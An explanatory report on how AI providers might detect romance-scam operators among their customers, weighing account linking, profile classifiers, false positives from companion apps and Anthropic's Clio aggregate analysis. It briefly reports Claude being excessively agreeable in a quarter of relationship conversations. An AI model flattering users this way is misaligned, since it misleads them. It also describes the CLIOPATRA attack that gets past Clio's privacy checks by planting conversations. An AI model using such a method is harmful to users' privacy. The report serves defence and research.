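Mistakes sometimes affect many accounts at once. On a Monday in August 2026, WhatsApp locked a number of users in India and elsewhere out of their accounts for a 24-hour review. "Sometimes we get this wrong," a spokesperson said in The Hitavada's *Several WhatsApp users say accounts ‘put under review’* (2026). The company didn't say what had triggered the reviews, according to Hindustan Times' *WhatsApp reacts as multiple accounts, including in India, put under review* (2026). In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta promised more comprehensive fraud data. The most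 useful addition would be the share of bans that staff found to be wrong when they checked a random sample.

### From one account to a network

Tracing links between accounts is probably the WhatsApp method most useful to an AI provider. In 2026 the company described this method to India's Supreme Court in a case about "digital arrest" scams, in which callers pose as police officers and demand money from frightened people. WhatsApp starts with each tip from the authorities, looks for connected accounts, bans the whole network and then uses what it has learned to build automatic defences.

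In January 2026 the authorities sent WhatsApp about 3,800 scam-related accounts, of which only 17 concerned digital arrest. WhatsApp banned 9,400 accounts for that scam, according to The Statesman's *WhatsApp blocks 9,400 accounts linked to ‘Digital Arrest’ scams*. That is about 550 bans for every relevant tip, but WhatsApp attributes the total to its own independent detection as well as to following links, and gives no breakdown. It also doesn't say how many of the bans were mistakes.

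Bar and Bench's *WhatsApp banned 9,400 accounts used for digital arrest scams in 2026* lists some of the links between the accounts, including reused media and overlapping infrastructure. WhatsApp also started logging display names, matching the logos in profile pictures and keeping a database of known scam material. These methods work well against a scammer who calls himself "Delhi Police" and uses a police badge as his photo. A romance scammer who uses a woman's name, such as "Ella", and an ordinary portrait gives them much less to match, unless the group reuses the portrait. Romance networks do sometimes reuse the same type of persona, though. In the case closest to this kind of fraud, Meta removed over 15,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts and other items whose personas were Japanese women seeking relationships with millennials and older men.

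Researchers have also looked for accounts that do the same things at about the same time, without starting from a tip. The best-known system is SynchroTrap, which researchers from Duke University and Facebook published in 2014. It lists what each account did, when, and from which network address or to which page, then compares accounts in pairs. Suppose two accounts each log in ten times in a week, and on eight occasions they use the same address in the same hour. Together they have 12 distinct combinations of address and hour and share eight of them, so their similarity is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. Two unrelated accounts that match once by chance share one of 19, a similarity of 0.05. The software links every pair whose similarity is above a chosen threshold, and accounts joined by a chain of links form a group.

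In one month on Facebook and Instagram, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Its estimated precision, based on manual checks of samples, was 99% or higher. Recall is much harder to measure because nobody has a list of the accounts that such a system misses.

That precision figure is old, and it came from a problem better suited to the method. Many of the accounts were doing the same thing to the same object, such as liking one page, and a thousand honest people rarely do that together week after week. Scam workers in a compound write to different people and wait for different replies, but they share a building and a shift, which is at least part of what WhatsApp means by overlapping infrastructure.

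### Five accounts and a shared address

A small invented example shows how an AI provider could score such links, and how the scores go wrong. Five accounts have these records:

| Account | Payment card | Network address | Active hours in Cambodia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | X | 08:00–20:00 |
| B | 1 | X | 08:00–20:00 |
| C | 2 | X | 08:00–20:00 |
| D | 2 | Y | 20:00–08:00 |
| E | 3 | X | 08:00–20:00 |

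Assume the provider gives a pair of accounts six points for the same card, four for the same network address and one for the same hours. It treats five points or more as a link. (A real provider would derive the points from groups that its investigators had already confirmed.)

A and B match on everything and score 11. C and D share only a card and score six. A, B, C and E all share an address and a shift, so every pair among them scores at least five. D has nothing in common with A, B or E, but its link to C lets the provider group all five accounts into one network.

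Then an investigator finds that X belongs to a VPN used by 3,000 of the provider's customers. Sharing X is now weak evidence, so she cuts it from four points to half a point. A and B still score 7.5 together, and C and D still score six. But C's score with A or B falls to 1.5, as do all of E's scores. The network splits into two pairs, and E, who might be a student in Phnom Penh with a VPN subscription, drops out.

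If A, B, C and D really were one fraud group, the correction makes the provider lose the connection between its two halves. The provider can't solve this by ignoring VPNs, because most of the scam workers who told Gressel and colleagues how they used AI mentioned reaching ChatGPT through one. It also can't safely leave the address at four points, because the 3,000 customers form about 4.5 million pairs, and any two who keep the same hours would count as linked.

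A university network causes the same false link without a VPN. Thousands of students may share a few IP addresses, and they are awake at similar times. Both signals follow from living on one campus, so adding up their points as if they were separate evidence exaggerates the link.

If five colleagues at a translation agency share an office and the agency pays for their accounts with the company card, every pair correctly scores 11, because one business controls all the accounts. The score measures common control, not fraud, so the provider needs other evidence, such as a tip or one confirmed scam account, to decide whether the group is doing any harm.

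### Fake dating profiles

Dating services can look for fraud even earlier, when a scammer has written a profile but not yet messaged anyone. *Automatically Dismantling Online Dating Fraud* (2019) presents what it describes as the first system for detecting this fraud automatically. The system is designed to catch scammers as they create profiles or before they start talking to anyone, because spam filters do badly against people who write to each victim by hand.

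The system classifies three parts of a profile separately: the demographic details (such as age, sex and occupation), the written description and the pictures. According to *Tainted Love* (2023), a review of research on romance fraud, if the demographic details are complete, the system uses a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many small decision trees. If some are missing, it uses naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from the available details. A final classifier weighs the three results to decide whether the profile is a scam.

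The researchers tested the classifier on profiles from a dating site and a public list of scammers' profiles. It classified about 97% of the profiles correctly. About 96% of the profiles it flagged belonged to scammers (precision), and it caught about 93% of the scammers' profiles (recall). It wrongly flagged about 1% of the ordinary profiles.

These results depend on the proportion of scams in the data. About a quarter of the profiles were scams, presumably far more than on most dating sites. If only 100 of every 100,000 new profiles were fraudulent, a detector with the same recall and the same 1% false-alarm rate would catch 93 scammers and flag about 1,000 honest people. Its precision would fall from 96% to about 9%. A service could still use it to decide whose photographs to check by hand, but banning everyone it flagged would remove ten or eleven honest people for each scammer.

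Later work also used account behaviour. *Tainted Love* found six papers on detecting fraudulent profiles or scammers with machine learning. One of them, on the Chinese app Momo, used posts per day, comments received and the photos in posts. These features helped, but the text users wrote in posts and comments helped more. Another paper describes a browser add-on that searches the web for a profile and checks whether the same person appears alongside scam-related terms.

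The 2019 detector and the add-on were both built before scammers could use a model to generate a new description and face for every profile. A reverse image search can find a stolen photograph of a soldier but not a newly generated portrait. Demographic details may remain more useful for detection, because the scammer still has to pose as someone the target would want to meet. How well any of these detectors would work on today's profiles is unknown, and dating companies appear to have published very little about their own methods.

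### Which methods an AI provider can borrow

An AI provider has different evidence from a messaging service, and more of it in some respects.

| Evidence | WhatsApp | AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Phone number, carrier, network address | Email or phone number, network address |
| Payment | Little, since the service is free | Cards and invoices for paying customers |
| Activity | Messages sent, to how many people, how fast | Requests, their length and timing |
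| Reaction of the target | Blocks and reports | None |
| Social ties | Contacts and groups | None |
| Text | Only what users report | Both sides of the conversation, unless its contract forbids storing it |
| Operator's instructions | None | System prompts |

An AI provider can use WhatsApp's registration checks almost unchanged, comparing a new account's address and phone number with those of accounts it has banned. It loses the protection of requiring a SIM card if an email address is enough to sign up.

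Linking also carries over, and billing records should strengthen it, because strangers share a network address far more often than a card. Billing records don't help with free accounts such as Okindo's, which have no card. For API accounts, the provider can also compare fingerprints of system prompts. In the example above, an identical persona in the prompts of B and C would have linked the two halves of the group again after the VPN lost its points. A popular prompt creates false links just as a VPN address does, so the provider should give a prompt fewer points the more accounts use it.

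Limits on sending speed work poorly on AI services. Sending 100 messages in 15 seconds is almost certain proof of abuse on WhatsApp, but it is ordinary API traffic for a shop's chatbot. Automation isn't suspicious on an API either, since developers buy access in order to automate things. A missing typing indicator would be informative only in a chat product made for people, and scam workers in compounds mostly use those products by hand, so this signal would miss most of them.

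WhatsApp also sees first contact, the stage of the fraud that is easiest to detect from behaviour, because the scammer writes to large numbers of strangers, most of whom don't answer and some of whom complain. OpenAI's cases showed that scammers often make little use of a model at this stage. An AI provider mostly sees the later conversation with a target who replies willingly, when many of the signs that identify a scammer on WhatsApp are gone.

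An AI provider's biggest disadvantage is the lack of complaints from targets. A target who becomes suspicious can report a phone number to WhatsApp, but usually doesn't know that an AI company is involved, let alone which one. The provider also lacks its customer's contacts, so it can't tell whether the customer is writing to a sister or a stranger.

An AI provider also has fewer ways to respond, because the target isn't using its service. Meta is testing an alert on Facebook for friend requests from accounts that look suspicious, for example because the two people have few friends in common or the other profile gives a different country. Many innocent requests fit that description, but a needless warning does little harm. On Messenger, when a chat with a new contact resembles a common scam, Meta asks the user whether to share recent messages for an AI review. The review covers only messages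 that the user agrees to share, although the scammer hasn't agreed. An AI provider can't warn the target or ask for their consent, because it has no way to reach them. It has to act on its own customer, by asking questions, restricting the account or banning it. Evidence that justifies a warning on Facebook may be much too weak to justify those steps.

The AI provider could still learn of the missing complaints through other companies, as when WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead on the Poipet network. In March 2026, Meta, OpenAI and Match Group, which owns several large dating apps, were among the companies that signed a voluntary accord against online scams. If a dating app shared the phone numbers and email addresses of banned scammers, an AI provider could search its registration records for them and then look for linked accounts, without reading any conversations.

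## Companion apps, writers and others who look like scammers

A provider with no tip from a dating app or the police must start from its own traffic. Counting parallel conversations and having software score how intimate they are would flag an operator running a hundred copies of "Ella", but it would also flag many customers who are defrauding nobody.

### Companion and role-play apps

Companion apps meet every part of this test. The system prompt gives the model a name, an age and a personality, thousands of people may be talking to the characters at once, and much of the talk is affectionate or sexual. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of five popular companion apps, found erotic content, game-like rewards and substantial dark patterns, meaning designs that push people towards choices they might not otherwise make. Because companion apps can also put emotional pressure on users,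 such pressure is a poor sign of fraud.

| Feature | Companion app | Fraudulent persona | Where a provider might see the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Name, age, job and tastes in the system prompt | The same | Nowhere |
| First contact | The user opens the app and picks a character | The scammer usually writes to a stranger | Opening messages, if a model writes them |
| Conversation | Affectionate, sometimes for months | Affectionate for days or months, then about money | The text, once money comes up |
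| Payment | Subscriptions and extras bought in the app | Investments, fees or metered chat | The text, unless the app does the charging |
| Other services | The character exists only in its app | The scammer moves the target to a private messaging app | The text |
| User's belief | The character is software | The character is a person | Store listing and advertising |
| Crisis help | Referrals to a helpline | Probably none | System prompt, replies and the operator's website |

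The last row reflects recent laws on companion chatbots in 12 US states. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all 12 states require operators to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer the user to help. California, Oregon and Washington also require operators to publish details of how they do this. A provider could look for that page without reading any conversations. Finding it should count only slightly in an operator's favour, because a fraudster can quickly copy one. A small foreign developer may not have the page because it has never heard of the rule.

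### Writers, dating assistants and hired chatters

A novelist with thirty characters may ask a model for love letters, quarrels and a convincing swindler in one week. That account would show many personas and a lot of intimate text. Role-play and fiction also overlap. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of the chatbot site Character.AI, found two main uses, intimate role-play and story exploration. Some of the site's characters combined the two by placing a defined relationship in a particular setting.

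Unlike a scammer, a novelist isn't writing to a real person who replies. A scammer's target answers after minutes or hours, in their own style, while a novelist can request both sides of a conversation at once. Request times might show some of this difference, although a reader of interactive fiction also sends one line at a time. A game studio is harder to distinguish from a scammer because its characters talk to thousands of real players.

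Dating-message assistants suggest replies to a user's matches. Their traffic looks much like that of the reply software sold to scam compounds: both draft flirtatious messages for thousands of conversations under one API key, and both process text from people who never agreed to share it. Labels that distinguish end users would help by showing how many conversations each person has. Someone looking for a partner might have five or ten open, while the scam workers in the earlier example had 40 a day. A determined dater could also have 40, but probably not every day for months.

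Agencies that write for paid-chat performers are the hardest to distinguish from scammers. Some performers on subscription sites such as OnlyFans hire an agency to answer fans in their name. The agency's workers may work in shifts, handle dozens of fans each, share a persona and have a sales target. Their messages can also move from affection to a request for money, the same change of subject that would expose an investment scam.

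It is debatable whether such an agency is honest, because a fan may believe that the performer herself is writing to him. But the performer is real, and the fan receives the pictures he pays for. A provider could ask the agency to show that the performer hired it. That would be difficult for a scam compound, but not impossible, because scam groups also hire people to appear on video calls.

### Researchers and bots that waste scammers' time

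Research on relationship fraud can look more suspicious than the fraud itself. For their filter test, Gressel and colleagues generated 250 dialogues, with about 70,000 turns of romance baiting that followed a scammer's playbook. The instructions alone would set off almost any scanner, whereas a scam worker who uses a model only to translate never has to explain the plan to it.

Bots that keep scammers talking, such as the ones Spokoyny and Eder built, have the same conversations as scam accounts but take the victim's role. The persona might be a lonely pensioner with savings, and the account would contain many parallel conversations full of real scam messages. Software could check whether the model writes or translates the requests for money, as it would in a scam account, or whether they arrive in incoming messages. This check requires access to message content and works only after the scammer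 has asked for money.

### People who paste in a suspicious chat

Someone who asks ChatGPT whether a new friend's investment advice is genuine may paste in weeks of messages from a real scam. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it for scams. It also saw the model correctly identify scams from every scam operation in that report. A provider that searches for the known text of a scam will therefore find both the scammers and the people they wrote to. If a scanner flagged all such text equally, as few as one in four flagged uses would be fraudulent.

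OpenAI didn't explain how it measured the ratio. Its newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* attributes the ratio to OpenAI investigator Jack Stubbs and says that "scam checks" account for around 15 million messages a month. The newsletter compares attempts by scammers with people protecting themselves, while OpenAI's summary of a talk by Stubbs compares attempts with "scam-detection interactions". One person can have many interactions, so these could be quite different ratios.

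A rough calculation gives another reason for caution. If both sides of the ratio are in messages, 15 million checks imply at least 5 million scam messages a month. About 830 workers could send 5 million if each worked a shift every day and sent 200 messages a shift, the rate assumed earlier for a worker like Okindo. The UN estimated that the region's scam industry had around 300,000 workers. Either most of them hardly use ChatGPT, which isn't what Gressel's interviewees said, or OpenAI recognises only a small part of the scam traffic, or the two sides of the ratio are in different units. The figure is good evidence that scam-checking is common, but weak evidence of how much fraud passes through ChatGPT.

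Wrongly banning these users would be especially harmful, because it would cut off people who are asking for help. They are also the only targets an AI provider can warn directly. They are usually easy to recognise from the text, because they share one conversation and ask about it. But a target who suspects nothing may ask for dating advice instead. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that Claude was excessively agreeable in 25% of conversations about relationships. In some, it helped people read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness at their request.

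### How common intimate conversations are

Many people have used AI for companionship, but it accounts for a small share of conversations on general chatbots. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that 20.2% of survey respondents had used an AI companion at least once. Of those, 44% did so at least weekly, or about 9% of everyone surveyed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites a survey in which 16% of US adults had used AI for social companionship.

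In a 2026 study of about 639,000 Claude conversations, each from a different user, Anthropic found that about 6% asked for personal guidance. Of those, 12% concerned relationships, or roughly 0.7% of all conversations. An earlier Anthropic study found that companionship and role-play together made up under 0.5% of conversations, according to BusinessGhana's *Low usage of AI for companionship*. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* reports that relationships, feelings and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of ChatGPT use in 2025.

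*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a higher figure, based on participants' own chat logs. The average share of turns in which they treated ChatGPT as a companion rose from 5.7% in May 2024 to 9.1% by mid-2025. The paper defines companion use more broadly, including conversations about mental health, and its participants may not be typical users.

Role-play is far more common on APIs, at least on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens processed by models whose weights anyone can download. Those models handled around a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Among companies that supply closed models, role-play made up 10% of Anthropic's usage on OpenRouter and 25% of Google's in November 2025, according to a table published by the investor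 Tunguz (2025).

These percentages overstate the share of conversations, because a long role-play sends its history again with each new message, which adds to its token count. OpenRouter's customers may also differ from direct customers of Anthropic or Google. Even so, the gap between under 0.5% of Claude conversations and 10% of Claude's OpenRouter usage is wide enough to suggest that a test for intimacy will produce more false alarms on an API than in a chat product.

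OpenRouter got its figures by using software to classify a random sample of about 0.25% of requests, based on at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. The researchers saw only the resulting categories, which shows that a service can measure intimate use without showing anyone the conversations. But a "role-play" category wouldn't identify fraud, because the opening of a prompt often contains the persona, and a scammer's persona would probably get the same label as a companion's.

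### Twenty fraudulent accounts in 100,000

To see the effect of the look-alikes, suppose a provider has 100,000 API accounts, of which 20 are fraudulent and 500 belong to lawful look-alikes. The provider runs a test for accounts that hold many intimate conversations at once.

| Group | Accounts | Share flagged | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Lawful look-alikes | 500 | 90% | 450 |
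| Everyone else | 99,480 | 0.1% | about 99 |
| Total | 100,000 | | about 567 |

Recall is 90%, but precision is 18 ÷ 567, or about 3%. For every fraudulent account the test finds, it flags about 30 honest ones.

If fraud were ten times as common, with 200 fraudulent accounts and still 500 look-alikes, the same test would flag 180 frauds, 450 look-alikes and 99 others. Its precision would rise to about 25%.

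Making the test more accurate on ordinary accounts would barely help. Even if it flagged none of the 99,480, precision would be only 3.8%. The test measures intimacy at scale, which frauds and look-alikes share, so it flags both groups at the same rate and leaves the ratio unchanged at 25 look-alikes for each fraud.

The number of look-alikes matters more, and nobody outside the providers can easily check it. With 2,000 look-alikes instead of 500, precision would fall below 1%. The OpenRouter data make a larger number plausible, but they count tokens, and a few big apps could produce most of those tokens.

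A ban based on this test alone would be indefensible, but the test is still useful for deciding where to look. It narrows 100,000 accounts to 567 and raises the chance that a given account is fraudulent from one in 5,000 to about one in 31. Later checks can raise that chance further if they measure something that separates a companion app from a scam, such as what the operator tells its users.

### Disclosure as a dividing line

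Legislators have concentrated on whether people know they are talking to software. All 12 state laws require operators to disclose this. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. More may follow, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

Companion chatbot laws differ in ways that affect what a provider could check. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, requires a notice that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was human. An app marketed openly as an AI girlfriend may therefore need no notice for adults. Washington's law is stricter, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). From January 2027, operators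 there must give every user a notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that, and must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, even when asked.

Washington's rule could make system prompts more informative. An instruction never to admit to being an AI was ambiguous in the dating-app case, but operators with users in Washington will soon have a legal reason to remove it. The provider could tell every operator whose prompt contains the instruction about the rule, then look more closely at those that keep it.

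Children have extra protection. California's Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, requires operators to determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). A New York law signed in October 2026 bars chatbots from pretending to children that they are human (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required disclosure of AI use since 2 August 2026. The duty falls on the company that puts the app on the market, which is usually the operator rather than the model's supplier. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI companions among the systems covered. Disclosure is not required where the use of AI is obvious. According to the law firm Covington, a draft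 of the guidelines suggested that this exception might cover computer-controlled characters in video games but perhaps not avatars in immersive environments.

A duty to disclose AI use also can't separate all fraud from lawful use, because the guidelines exempt translation tools and AI-written replies that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main party to the conversation. A man who edits a suggested message to his date needn't mention the AI, and a scam worker who pastes a ChatGPT reply into WhatsApp is in the same position under this rule, although the fraud itself is illegal with or without AI. Most of the workers in OpenAI's cases used ChatGPT in roughly this way.

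The guidelines require disclosure from a paid-chat agency if software answers fans by itself, but not if workers review each message. A provider would often see the same requests in both cases.

Disclosure rules may also cover some useful deception. Systems built solely for scientific research are exempt, as are those the law authorises to detect crime. A hobbyist's scam-baiting bot may be neither, so on a literal reading it might have to tell the scammer that it is an AI.

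Disclosure is therefore most useful for apps in which a model answers people automatically. Even there, it rules out only the lie that the chatbot is human, and a chatbot that admits to being software can still recommend a fake trading platform.

### Mistaken bans and appeals

When a provider bans an operator by mistake, the operator's users suffer too. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. *Me and My Bot* (2026) describes users who wrote on Reddit of grief and the loss of a partner, and moderators who posted suicide prevention resources. Within weeks, the company began restoring what it had removed. The users who posted were probably among the most upset, but Replika had only changed its product, whereas a ban could make a companion vanish overnight. An operator that moves to another company's model may not be able to reproduce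 the companion's personality.

If the 450 look-alikes in the example had 2,000 users each, banning them all would affect 900,000 people. But a single missed fraud group may have hundreds of targets, some of whom will lose their savings. A provider can reasonably inconvenience several honest operators to stop one such group, for example by asking what their product is and limiting their growth until they answer. Limiting growth protects people whom a scammer hasn't yet contacted and lets existing users keep talking. It does little for targets who are about to pay, so strong evidence of fraud still justifies an immediate ban.

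Reading the conversations first would prevent many mistakes, but it would intrude on users' privacy. If reviewers read 20 conversations from each of the 567 flagged accounts, only 360 of the 11,340 would come from fraudulent accounts. About 9,000 would come from the look-alikes, which the test selected because their conversations are intimate. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, mental health was the subject of 24.3% of companion use, and Aubakirova and colleagues classified 15.4% of role-play tokens as adult content. Many of the people who wrote such messages are end users who have never dealt with the provider. Reviewers should therefore check store listings, websites and system prompts before they open any conversations.

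OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers appeal a ban but, as at WhatsApp, the number of successful appeals would be a poor measure of mistakes. Suppose the provider in the example banned all 567 accounts, and a fifth of the 549 honest customers appealed and won. It would reverse about 110 bans, or 19% of the total, even though 97% were wrong.

An appeal is also easier for some look-alikes than others. A companion app's developer can point to its store listing and sign-up screen, and a university researcher can show an ethics approval. A novelist may have nothing to show except an unfinished manuscript. The companion app's users have no account with the provider, so they can't appeal.

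## Clio and the analysis of conversations in aggregate

A provider can have software sort conversations into groups and let staff read only a description of each group. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built to do this. Anthropic uses it to study how people use Claude and to detect misuse, with different privacy protections for each purpose.

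### From a conversation to a named group

Imagine that someone asks Claude how to answer a flirtatious message from Marco in Leeds. For research, Clio would handle the conversation in five steps:

1. A small, cheap model reads the whole conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions are to leave out private details, so the answer might be "the user wants help replying to a romantic message". Clio also records simple facts, such as the language and the number of turns.
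2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and puts nearby descriptions into the same group.
3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of descriptions from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
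5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

A large sample can produce thousands of groups, so Clio then arranges them under broader headings. The analyst might see "help with dating messages" and a count, but no mention of Marco or Leeds. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, nearly all of it for the first step.

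### Tests with invented and real conversations

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of conversations, which covered 18 topics related to harmful subjects. The researchers think this was partly because Claude was evasive both when writing those conversations and when sorting them.

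People also checked samples of Clio's work on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 descriptions accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical group didn't clearly belong there.

These are good results for sorting by subject. But the tests didn't include telling a fraudulent romance from a fictional one, which is much harder than telling financial planning from theology.

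To test privacy, the researchers had a model rate text from 5,000 real conversations on a five-point scale. It detected private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the descriptions and none of the group summaries. They had first tested the model on 1,237 prepared examples, and it rated 98% of them correctly. The definition of private information was broad enough to include details that could identify a 15-person business.

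### Safety investigations without the anonymity

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it can link the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see them. According to *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's web page announcing the system, these staff look for groups whose titles suggest a breach of the rules, then identify accounts to review. At that time, Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically based on Clio's output.

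Tamkin and colleagues describe three networks of accounts that Anthropic found with Clio and removed. In the first, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they were a spam operation. The second used the same complex prompt structure across many accounts to generate sexually explicit role-play. The third resold access to Claude. Some of these accounts varied their text enough that a search for matching strings would miss them, but Clio still grouped them because their text had a similar meaning.

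Anthropic's August 2025 threat report also credits Clio with finding a malware developer. The method suits malware better than courtship because a short description of the request can reveal the harm. The explicit role-play network is closer to relationship fraud, with many accounts running similar intimate conversations. But it was easier to investigate because Anthropic's rules banned the content itself, so investigators didn't need to know what anyone had told the person on the other end.

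### Comparing groups with existing classifiers

Anthropic used Clio to look for mistakes made by its existing classifiers, which are programs that flag individual conversations as harmful. Claude scored 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they seemed. The researchers then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

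Disagreements between the scores and the flags were more useful. Groups with high scores but few flags probably contained conversations the classifiers had missed. One such group contained translations of sexually explicit text, which the classifiers often failed to flag. Groups with many flags but low scores pointed to false alarms, including flags on job seekers' requests for advice on their own CVs and on players' discussions of combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters.

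The translation result is relevant to fraud because many scam workers in OpenAI's cases used ChatGPT mainly to translate. A provider could check whether its fraud classifier also performs worse on translated messages.

But this comparison can't reveal a mistake that both systems make. If the classifier doesn't flag "Have you eaten yet?" and Claude gives it a score of 1, the results match and nobody looks further. Gressel and colleagues' filter test suggests that this could easily happen during trust-building.

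### Four sources of intimate conversation

These invented numbers show how the method would work on relationship fraud. A provider handles 100 million conversations a month, 0.5% of them intimate, and draws a random sample of one million from the full 100 million.

| Source of intimate conversations | Conversations in the month | Expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Honest companion app | 200,000 | 2,000 |
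| Dating apps with undisclosed AI personas | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Ring of five scam workers | 1,000 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 199,000 | 1,990 |
| Total | 500,000 | 5,000 |

The companion app and the dating apps would both be easy to see. Both might appear under a title like "romantic role-play with a fictional character", and Clio might put them in the same group, because its first step removes names and other details that distinguish one persona from another. The descriptions don't include what the users believe, which is the important difference between the two kinds of app.

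If the minimum group size is 50 conversations, a ring with only ten would probably disappear from the results because they can't form a group of their own. A fraud run through a single API account could also be missed, even with 100,000 conversations, because a group must include a minimum number of accounts.

Turning off both minimums, as Anthropic does for safety work, would help with the API account but not much with the ring. Even if all ten of the ring's conversations fell into one group of about 100, the group's title would describe the other ninety or so.

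A narrower search would work better. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and then ran Clio on those alone. The provider in the example could do the same with the month's 500,000 intimate conversations. The ring's 1,000 could then fill about ten groups, if they resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. But software would have to examine all 100 million conversations to find the intimate ones. At Clio's 2024 price, describing that many would cost about $49,000 a month, which a large provider could easily afford, so the main drawback is the loss of privacy.

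The provider can also choose first-step questions that would separate more of the frauds from other romantic conversations. Examples are "Does either person mention an investment or a fee?" and "Does the persona avoid a video call?", though honest companion characters avoid video calls too. A general question such as "What is this conversation about?" will mostly produce the answer "romance". Asking what happened to the persona that day could expose a scripted plot, such as the one Gressel's agent followed, because Clio groups descriptions by meaning rather than wording.

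Each question needs a "none" option. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing is wrong. "How does this persona deceive the user?" would therefore make every companion app look deceptive. The instructions for naming groups also favour titles that clearly describe harm, so a title can sound worse than most of the conversations in its group.

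Anthropic also warns that two runs on the same data produce different groups. If a group of romantic conversations doubles in size between June and July, that may reflect a new fraud or only a change in how the traffic was grouped. To measure growth, a provider should instead count answers to a fixed question.

Clio might be better at detecting a compound's back-office work. A cluster titled "Translate records of staff fines and debts" is unusual enough to attract attention, although it would also include some honest employers.

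### Anthropic Insights and an outside attack

In August 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and published results from a pilot with outside researchers. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The teams received only group descriptions and counts, after Anthropic's staff had reviewed every description and removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of them. The pilot excluded API customers, so its results don't cover traffic like the dating studio's.

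Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then tried for two weeks to identify users from the published groups and failed. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, which will also make small fraud rings harder to see in research results. The audit covered only the released data, not Anthropic's internal use of the system for safety investigations.

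Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a stronger attacker who can add their own conversations before the analysis. They ran a local copy of Clio on real public chats mixed with invented medical ones. An attacker who knew only a patient's age, sex and one symptom could extract the disease from up to 65% of the medical chats with almost no errors. Across four families of models, the automatic privacy check flagged none of the 163 group summaries that revealed a disease.

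The 65% figure comes from a copy of Clio that ran on Qwen, a family of Chinese open models. On Claude models, which Clio's instructions were written for, the attacker named a disease for 17% of the chats and was right every time. These tests used about 1,000 chats. With 100,000 chats and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the figure for Claude was 2%.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely difficult, because an outsider wouldn't know a study's questions or dates in advance and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers know the study design, and that Anthropic itself has reported people sending Claude huge numbers of conversations through fake accounts. The experiment shows that Clio's protections can fail together, but not that anyone has made them fail on the real system. The risk is also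 mainly in sharing results, because a fraud team that already has permission to open accounts learns little more from a leaky summary.

Annamalai and colleagues describe similar systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI's system assigns conversations to preset categories and publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users.

### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. Differential privacy instead adds random noise to provide a mathematical guarantee. The published results should be almost equally likely whether or not a particular conversation was in the data, so nobody can learn much about that conversation from the results.

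Let *x* and *x′* be two sets of conversations that are identical except that one contains a single extra conversation. Let *M* be the analysis, including its random noise, and *E* any set of possible results. *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger privacy guarantee. δ (delta) is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail, and it can be zero. If ε is 0.04 and δ is zero, e^ε is about 1.04, so a result with a 50% chance of appearing without your conversation in the data has at most a 52% chance with it.

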